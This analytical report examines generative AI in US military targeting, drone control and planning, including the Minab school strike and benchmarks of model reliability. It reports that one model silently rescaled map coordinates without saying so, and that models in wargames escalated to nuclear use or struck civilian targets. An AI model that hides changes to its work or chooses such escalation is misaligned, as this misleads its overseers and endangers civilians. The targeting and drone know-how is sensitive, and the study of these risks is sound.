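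100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 targets a day,

which is the daily figure that Kane and Chaudhry cite from the same book. Yet the first day of the war reached only about a fifth of it. The likeliest explanation is that software can now produce lists faster than forces can check and strike what is on them. If so, the number of strikes reveals little about what the LLM contributed.

Token counts are better evidence that people used it. The department told Breaking Defense that peak daily use on Maven rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens a day. CSIS had estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users. That would average 250,000 tokens a day per user, which is about Breaking Defense's upper figure for one heavy user with a paid account. Agents that reread long reports at every step could account for much of this. Nobody has published a breakdown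 by task, and the department declined to give examples from Iran. The department and Palantir also declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security explains that the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been part of the military site.

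Counts of the dead in the Minab strike range from 156 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. That month, US senators put the reported total at 175 or more, including about 120 children, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, which Egypt Independent repeats.

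There is little doubt that the missiles were American. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and in May its head, Admiral Cooper, said that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. But AP (2026) noted in July that there was still no final accounting, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not published the inquiry or set a date for publication. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

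The UN mission published its own findings in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and rejected the idea that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door. That finding implies that US forces aimed at the building, but not necessarily that the people who chose it knew it was a school.

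Most of the reporting suggests that the strike on the Iranian school relied on an old record. American files still labelled the site as an IRGC facility. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and wrote a note, but it never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school on the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who didn't compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

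Alerts in the military's target-development platform may also have given officials a reason to stop. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that the platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed repeated calls to recheck it for the sake of "expediency".

AI's role is less certain, and the reporting on it has changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg's later investigation, as EconoTimes summarises it, gave Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended attacking the site on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.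 Work on the proposed target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. Retired General David Petraeus has said that a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

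Both versions could be true. People could have introduced the error and Maven could then have carried it onto the list, because any program that sorts a database will pass on a false entry, whether it uses an LLM or a simple formula. None of these accounts identifies Claude as the component that recommended the school as a target. It is also unclear from them whether a slower process would have saved the school. More time might have allowed civilian-harm specialists to get involved, or a reviewer might have spent longer looking at the same old label and still approved the target.

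The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and making wider use of AI to verify intelligence. This makes sense because a multimodal model could compare old and new photographs of thousands of sites and flag changes such as a new wall or a playground, though it would not help much if people overrode its warnings too.

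### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Supporters of Maven often cite how few staff targeting now needs. The US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people. About two decades later, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match that cell's performance in exercises, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

A large reduction in staff is believable. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, has said that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, 2,000 people do as much analysis as 60 people analysing full-time. Eliminating data collection would therefore cut the cell to 60, and reaching 20 would also require faster analysis or less of it. Cukor was speaking loosely, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but whether the last part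 of the reduction comes from faster analysis or less analysis matters for the risk of errors.

The comparison is also limited because an exercise is easier than a war and because the military's communications and sensors had improved since 2003 for reasons unrelated to Maven. A headcount doesn't measure how many targets were correct. The result is weak evidence for generative models in particular, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022, and Palantir and Anthropic didn't announce their plan to bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024. Most of the reduction in staff probably came from putting scattered data on one map and using vision software for the first search.

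There is also a humanitarian argument. Stanley has said that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that a team in which each checks the other should make fewer. Large staffs using traditional methods also made mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The department could use error rates to show whether human-machine teams do better, but it has not published any for Iran.

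In *Beyond Targeting* (July 2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the military is neglecting kinds of planning other than targeting. For example, if Maven lets artillery units find and hit targets faster, those units will run out of ammunition sooner, and somebody has to work out which need shells first and how to deliver them. Decision-support software could track stocks, predict shortages and suggest deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also hope to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties.

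They expect getting the data to be harder than building the software. Much of the data sits with individual units in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets, where no planning tool can reach it, so their first recommendation is to make it accessible. They also want command centres to use the new tools during real operations, so that staff gain experience and engineers learn what goes wrong. The tools they propose for both cases do not yet exist, and they accept that these would bring new risks.

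The ammunition case is the stronger of the two, because a battery that receives the wrong shells will complain within hours, so errors are found quickly and can often be fixed. Air planning is less clearly "beyond targeting", because two of its stages cover choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The military is already moving in the recommended direction. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was using Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data.

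### NATO, Israel and China

NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, but there is little public detail about what they do with its language model. One known feature is a portal for sharing intelligence. American staff must check a document against disclosure rules before they can show it to an ally, which is notoriously slow. The portal tracks those rules, processes requests and sends approved material to partner networks, and an LLM helps users search the policies. Allied officers have also taken part in research on AI planning, such as the Canadian and British personnel in the Air Force's third experiment. Goecks and Waytowich first presented COA-GPT at a NATO symposium in Koblenz in April 2024.

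Israel's use of AI in targeting is better known than that of any country except the United States, but little of the evidence concerns generative models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Gospel and Lavender as systems that gather and analyse intelligence from many sources, mainly to support targeting decisions. Databases and classifiers can do that without an LLM. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London think tank RUSI, notes that the principles behind such systems are not new to the American or Israeli military. It warns that as the tools spread through office software and operational systems, people will think less carefully in order to work faster.

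The public evidence on China is mostly about experiments. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that China is trying out decision-support systems at the strategic and tactical levels. The Chinese user whom Anthropic linked to the Academy of Military Sciences worked with Claude on plans for attacking air defences, which suggests that people close to the military want generative models for planning. Chinese models are good enough to build on. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions MilChat, an assistant that answers questions about enemy equipment offline and runs on a version of the Chinese model Qwen. Because anyone can download Qwen, its use doesn't show which country's forces a tool is for. None of this evidence shows what a Chinese headquarters would rely on in an actual operation.

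## Can a generative model run a drone or a group of drones?

A generative model can turn a written order into routes for several drones and write much of the software that controls them, but simpler programs still fly the drones. An uncrewed system (a drone or other vehicle with no person on board, whether remotely piloted or autonomous) has several layers of control, and most proposals put generative models in the upper ones. The evidence comes mainly from simulations and a few small demonstrations. The main US programme, a prize contest, has not yet published results.

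### Five layers of control

| Layer | What it does | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Flight stabilisation | Keeps the aircraft level by adjusting the motors | Hundreds of times a second |
| Navigation | Estimates the drone's position and steers to the next waypoint | Several times a second or more |
| Perception | Finds objects in camera images | From one image every few seconds to 30 a second |
| Mission planning | Decides where to go, in what order and with which drone | Once per mission, plus any changes |
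| Operator's interface | Takes orders and shows results | Whenever an order or a report comes in |

On a small drone, stabilisation usually relies on a PID controller (short for proportional, integral, derivative), a formula much older than modern AI. It takes the error e, which is the difference between the tilt the drone should have and the tilt its sensors measure, and calculates

motor correction = a × e + b × (the sum of e over time) + c × (how fast e is changing).

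The first term increases the correction the further the drone tips. The second removes a small constant lean, such as one from a steady crosswind, and the third damps the movement so that the drone doesn't swing past level. Engineers tune a, b and c, and a cheap chip calculates the correction.

A large model is far too slow to keep a quadcopter stable. At 400 corrections a second, each one has to be ready within 2.5 milliseconds. A language model that takes three seconds to answer would miss 1,200 corrections, and the quadcopter would probably flip over well before then.

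Large models also need more computing power than a small drone can carry. At one byte per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), a model with two billion parameters needs about 2 GB of memory, which a small onboard computer can provide. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB, so it has to stay in a data centre. The drone could reach it by radio, but DroneDJ (2026) points out that battlefields are full of electronic interference and bandwidth is limited. Jamming would bring the drone down if its stabiliser ran in the data centre, but if only the planner runs there, a jammed drone can finish its route or fly home under a preset rule.

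Planning can tolerate a delay of a few seconds, and it is also where operators run short of time. Every extra drone needs its own waypoints and sends back another video feed for somebody to watch.

### From an order to a flight plan

The US military wants officers to command mixed fleets of drones in ordinary speech. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Department of Defense, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in opening a contest that offers up to $100 million for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) wants the software to translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of the warfare group, said people should be able to state the effects they want, their constraints and their priorities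 without clicking through menus.

In academic prototypes, generative models already do part of the work of running a drone. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Brinton, 2025) describes NELV, a system in which a language model interprets the instruction and other components choose the points to visit, plot the waypoints, generate the trajectory and monitor the flight. NELV succeeded on more than 97% of medium- and long-range missions between 2,000 pairs of US airports, and it translated each instruction in under three seconds. But airports have fixed names and positions, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well NELV would handle an order to search "this road".

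In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli (2026) tried closer control of a group, in which the language model received live data and issued commands throughout the mission. The tests covered six models and four kinds of mission in a simulator based on the ArduPilot autopilot software. Iannoli concludes that a model needs agent software around it and a standard description of each drone before it can produce dependable behaviour. Even then, managing a swarm in real time remains difficult.

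### Dividing the work among several drones

The most detailed recent figures come from *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Moscow and Hong Kong. An operator wrote one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. An agent on the ground, running on a Gemini, GPT or Qwen model, marked as many as 15 inspection points on an older aerial map. It showed them to the operator and then dispatched up to five simulated drones.

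Ordinary code divides the places among the drones. It starts with the farthest place and assigns each place to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that place added. In an early prototype, the models wrote this code, and one of them rescaled the map coordinates without reporting the change, which shifted every route. The researchers then stopped using the models for any geometry.

At least one drone found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. Average flight time for N drones was close to

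332 + 174/N seconds.

The 332 seconds is mostly the trip between the base and the search area, which every drone has to make both ways. Only the other 174 seconds can be shared, so a second drone saves 87 seconds and the next three together save about another 52. No number of drones could make the flight more than about 1.5 times faster than it is with one. The agents also needed more than two minutes of computing per mission. With that included, the total time fell from 657 seconds with one drone to 533 with five, and nearly all of the gain came from the second drone.

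That result is useful for planning a search from a single base, but the simulation left out wind, batteries, obstacles, enemy jamming and enemy fire. In a war, a commander may want five drones because two will probably be lost.

### Interpreting the video

A large multimodal model could describe every image a drone takes, but the drone would need a strong radio link to send it all that video. Sautenkov and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter model that could run on the drone, though in their tests it ran on a laptop. The model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether flames or smoke are visible, by returning the probability that the answer is yes. It writes no text, so in practice it is closer to older image classifiers than to a chatbot.

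The 244 successes are less impressive given the false alarms an operator would have to check. A mission counted as successful if at least one of the images it sent back showed the incident, and a typical mission sent back 37. In the house-fire missions, about 68% of the reported images showed the fire, and at that rate about 12 of the 37 would be false alarms.

In the test most like a road search, groups of three drones looked for vehicles stopped at a junction after a collision. They found them in 11 of 15 missions, but 15 missions are too few to compare the models with one another. Of the 11 failures across all the scenarios, five happened because the planning model sent no drone near the incident, and six because the image model missed the incident when a drone flew over it. The system could perform worse on unfamiliar ground, because Sautenkov and colleagues chose the questions and probability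 thresholds using the same maps they tested it on.

In military images, a model must also tell combatants from civilians. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models often marked civilians and ambulances as targets in staged drone images, though it notes that the tests did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy.

### Writing the drone's software

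A model can write a program before take-off to steer a drone, rather than steering it directly. Anthropic's tests with simulated drones worked this way, as does Drone-Bench, a benchmark that the testing company Andon Labs created in consultation with Anthropic. Andon Labs also tried letting models choose each movement, but the models did this badly and the drone was too slow to follow anyone.

In Drone-Bench, a drone must use a photograph to find a particular person in an office, then follow them. Andon Labs split this into five tasks: building a map of the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It compared fifteen models with baseline code that its staff had written with the help of AI coding tools. According to Anthropic and Andon Labs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, beat the baseline on every task except mapping,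 where it reached about 47% of the baseline.

Andon Labs then tried Fable 5 on a real drone, where it detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline. It also flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway, because errors in the map had affected how it located the drone and planned its path.

The figure of four jobs passed out of five comes from the best of ten runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three jobs, and Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that a model's consistent performance lags its best performance by about six months. For anyone fielding a drone, the average run is a better guide than the best one, and the worst run may matter more than either. The tests also took place at low speed on a single office floor, in conditions very different from those on a crowded street.

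*Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes an earlier demonstration in which AI wrote all the code for a drone command station, which Burke then used with a real drone in flight. The station was a web server on the drone itself, and an operator could reach it through a browser. Red Hot Cyber's *A step toward autonomous warfare* explains that low-level firmware such as ArduPilot runs underneath software of this kind, so the AI-written code covered only the upper layers. Burke used several tools, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, over a series of sessions, so the demonstration doesn't show that one model could have done the work in a single attempt.

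Models can also write code for the lower layers. A separate benchmark with almost the same name, Holder's DroneBench (2026), sets four tasks in building a control system from scratch, and recent models succeed more than half the time. Holder observes that simple techniques such as PID control still handle most of the control, but AI increasingly writes the code for them. A generative model can therefore affect how a drone balances without being on board or connected to it. A serious mistake in that code may show up on the first test flight.

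### "Search this road and report vehicles"

Suppose the staff in the depot case wants to know whether trucks still use the road to the four warehouses. An officer with three unarmed drones tells a voice-controlled planner, "Search this road and report vehicles."

The first errors can occur at the operator's interface. "This road" is unclear without a point on the map or an earlier message, and if two roads lead to the rail siding, the model may pick one without asking. If the model takes "vehicles" to mean military vehicles, it will leave out the food charity's vans, and the officer may conclude that no civilians use the road. The best protection, provided the officer reads the result, is to have the software highlight the stretch of road and restate the order precisely, as "six kilometres from the siding to the bridge, one pass, every vehicle including civilian ones".

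At the planning layer, the model places waypoints along the road. It may invent them, and a row of evenly spaced points where the road bends is a sign that it has. Sautenkov and colleagues' software automatically rejects some such answers. Ordinary code can also check that each point lies on a mapped road and that the batteries will last. However, a well-formed plan for the wrong road will pass all of these checks.

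The planner gives each drone a two-kilometre stretch. A truck that drives from one stretch into the next may appear in two reports, and a language model that summarises the reports could easily count it as two trucks. If the drones record the time and position of each sighting, code that compares them can usually merge the two sightings.

If somebody falsifies the satellite signal slowly and subtly, navigation may fail, as it usually did in Anthropic's tests. The drone would then search a parallel lane while reporting that it was over the road. Comparing the camera image with the map could reveal the problem, though less reliably over featureless fields.

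A multimodal model might describe a charity's white van carrying crates as a supply truck. If the drone sends back only text, the staff reads "supply truck heading for the warehouses" and cannot check it. If the drone also sends the image, a person can see the van, and a second picture from another angle may show the charity's name on its side. But a person who has already looked through a dozen false alarms may not look closely at the next picture. Sautenkov and colleagues had no human participants, so their study does not show whether operators would catch such errors.

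The stabiliser can't catch any of this, and it will hold the drone perfectly level over the wrong road.

With unarmed drones, people can still correct the report before anyone acts on it. Once it reaches the target file, it becomes one more item to be summarized. If the drones had been armed, ordered to destroy vehicles and allowed to attack without further approval, the model's interpretation of "vehicles" would have helped determine who died. Such drones would have been autonomous weapon systems, for which the US military has separate rules.

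*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with two of the companies in the contest. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. These limits are only partly reassuring, because the translation determines what "this road" and "vehicles" mean, and every later layer carries out that interpretation.

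### What exists and what is planned

The US military planned to buy about 60,000 small drones after a competition in September, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Buying these drones does not mean that a language model will command them.

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is still in development. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described a six-month contest and noted that true military swarming was largely unproven in combat. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced progress but no winner. It will publish results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Without those results, outsiders can't tell how often the software misinterprets an order, or whether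 it meets Donovan's condition that the human "always maintains a clear understanding" of what the system is doing and why.

SpaceX and xAI entered the contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal, during its dispute with the department. Google's submission was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The companies' interest suggests that they think the technology is within reach, but it does not show that anyone has fielded it.

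### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Department of Defense also wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. In *Under new management*, Williams (2026) calls this "new oversight", meaning management of the programmes rather than supervision of what the drones do.

Hegseth went further on 30 September and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, alongside headquarters such as Central Command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would also have some of the powers of an armed service, so that the same organisation could buy drones and learn from using them. The command doesn't exist yet, but a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous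 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department needs legislation from Congress and is aiming for 1 October 2027.

In an October letter, the team's two leaders wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". However, they chose to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that can be produced at scale, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Unless mistakes also count, a team that fields a flawed planner in three months would score better than one that spends six months finding the flaws.

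A one-page memo of 30 November set the next deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- By 4 December 2026, Project Agincourt was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it is to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers.
- By 7 January 2027, the department is to send President Trump its choice of commander.

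The talks with Congress are the only outside oversight among these steps. But according to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress would have less leverage if the department could build much of the command that way.

None of the reported milestones concerns human control of weapons or protection of civilians. These subjects may not belong in a one-page schedule, and the department's existing rules on autonomous weapons remain in force. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". But critics had raised both subjects months before the memo. In April, Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reported an expert's call for urgent action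 to protect civilians and ensure meaningful human control. The guidance due on 4 December would be a natural place to specify who must check a language model's reading of an order before the drones leave.

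## How reliable are generative models on military tasks?

Nobody has published an error rate for a generative model in real military work. The evidence comes from tests of general knowledge, simulated wars and multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. It suggests that a model can be dependable on one task and erratic on another, and that a few extra words in a prompt can change its advice.

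A model may state something false, change its answer when a question is reworded or asked again, repeat an outdated record, or favour one kind of decision. These errors have different causes, so fixing one often does not fix the others. For example, an officer can set a model to give the same answer every time, but that answer may still be false.

### False statements

A language model always has a most probable next word, even on a subject that its training text barely covered. If someone asks for the range of an obscure coastal missile, the model may answer "290 kilometres" because many missiles have about that range. Further training can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", but models still differ widely in how often they do.

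Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

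Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, is 67. This means that in every hundred questions it gets about 12 wrong and gives a partial answer or none to another nine. Its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 questions that it answers wrongly, is therefore about 57%.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have rates of only 4%, which means that when they can't answer correctly, they almost always admit they don't know. For an intelligence analyst, this may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy, because the analyst will check a reference book when a model admits ignorance but not when it guesses confidently. A model can have a low rate and still know very little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. If it answered only five questions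 in a hundred correctly (an assumed figure), it would answer about eight of the other 95 wrongly, so most of the answers it gave would be false.

None of the test's questions concerns military matters. The test also measures what a model recalls from memory, whereas a staff officer would usually give the model the relevant reports. Omissions then become the larger problem, as they were in MA-Bench. The recall figures matter more when an officer asks about something the reports don't cover, because the model may answer from memory in the same tone it uses for information from the reports.

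A newer model can be worse at including key facts. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely to leave them out than its predecessor, so it scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about software.

### Sensitivity to wording

A model calculates each probability from the exact text before it, so two prompts that mean much the same to an officer can produce different advice. In the depot case, one officer might ask for "options to stop the shelling" and another for "options to destroy the depot". The second wording implies a strike, so the model is unlikely to suggest watching the road for two more days.

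In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, measured how a few added sentences can affect models' answers. They gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios as multiple-choice questions. Half of the scenarios described an escalating crisis. The model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

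In some versions, the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

Part of that rise may be reasonable, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant to the decision. Answers also sometimes depended on the order of the options, which is irrelevant. On arms control questions with two options in random order, Llama 4 Maverick picked the second one 65% of the time. Position had much less effect on the escalation questions.

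The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. In a coalition headquarters, two allies working in different languages could ask the same model the same question and get different advice.

### Different answers to the same question

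Software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, a model recommends bombing the depot 60% of the time, shelling the siding 30% and waiting 10%. At T = 0.5, the software squares these probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability that the model recommends bombing approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the advice more repeatable but doesn't strengthen the case for bombing.

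Jensen and colleagues ran every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If every prompt were equally unstable, 43% agreement would mean a model departed from its usual answer about one time in six (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). The researchers reshuffled the options for each run, so a little of the disagreement may come from the order of the options.

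Agreement was much higher on other subjects. All five runs agreed on 99% of prompts about whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons, and the answer was nearly always no. An officer who had tried a model only on questions like that would have a poor idea of how it behaves in a crisis.

A staff that asks a model once sees only one of its possible answers. The model may recommend bombing the depot to one planner and waiting to another an hour later, and neither would have reason to think that the other answer was nearly as likely. Asking ten times would reveal both answers but not which plan was better, and a model that gives the same answer ten times may be consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

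### Poor or outdated source data

A model's stored knowledge stays fixed after training until the developer trains it again. If someone asks which brigade holds a bridge, a model without access to current reports can only guess or name a brigade from its training text, and that brigade may have left months ago.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The answer is then only as good as the collection. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out that models can't determine for themselves what is true or detect that important context is missing. A record that labels a building as a barracks looks the same in a prompt whether an analyst wrote it last week or ten years ago, unless the date is included.

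An error that a model copies from its source is harder to catch than a hallucination. A reviewer can expose an invented fact by checking the source, but if the source itself is wrong, the summary matches it and the reviewer approves the error. The outdated American record of the school in Minab could have passed such a check, although public reporting does not establish that a language model handled it.

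Ordinary software can help by showing the date beside each claim and flagging any target record that nobody has confirmed for a set period, such as six months. Better wording or a lower temperature would make no difference.

### Bias in judgement

A model's training text and the ratings people gave its earlier answers can bias it towards some decisions. Unlike random variation, this bias doesn't average out over repeated answers to the same question.

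The nuclear benchmark shows how hard it is to tell a bias from a reasonable judgement. Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in otherwise identical crises. On average, the eight models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

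A commander who used such a model to predict an opponent's next move would get a more alarming forecast for North Korea than for another country in the same position. That forecast could be right. Some states do threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The researchers decline to call the differences bias because that would require a neutral standard for comparison.

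A model's bias on one subject doesn't predict its bias on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. The question format probably exaggerated these refusals, because models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added a "None of the above" option in a small follow-up, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

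Scale AI, which employs four of the benchmark's seven authors, sells planning software to the US military. But the findings do little to promote such software, and the team has released the scenarios and answers for others to check.

### Simulated wars

A single question can't show how a model behaves when an opponent reacts. Rivera and colleagues began to study this in 2024 with a simulated crisis that later researchers have copied. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, one model played eight invented countries at once over 14 days, and each country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All of them escalated unpredictably, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings.

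*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted this design to study targeting. In each game, one model played all six invented countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 90 games, 30 with each of three models. Each game was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

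Every model attacked civilian targets in some games. Llama 3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Region made little difference to these numbers.

A game contained up to 252 actions (6 × 3 × 14), so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the total. Picking actions at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time. This is somewhat reassuring about their general tendencies, but much less so about their use in war, where deliberately striking one working hospital could be a war crime.

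Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a rough casualty value, averaged from three past attacks of the same kind. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values rank targets by how deadly similar attacks have been and don't predict how many people a particular strike would kill. Still, the rise suggests that testing only the opening moves of a crisis would miss the worst behaviour.

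In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

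| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each column gives the share of a model's games in which it escalated at least that far. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% is two games. In both, it had chosen a lower step and the accident rule moved it up to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Payne's 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, not the share in which they used nuclear weapons.

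In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position. Threats rarely worked, and after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other stepped back only 25% of the time.

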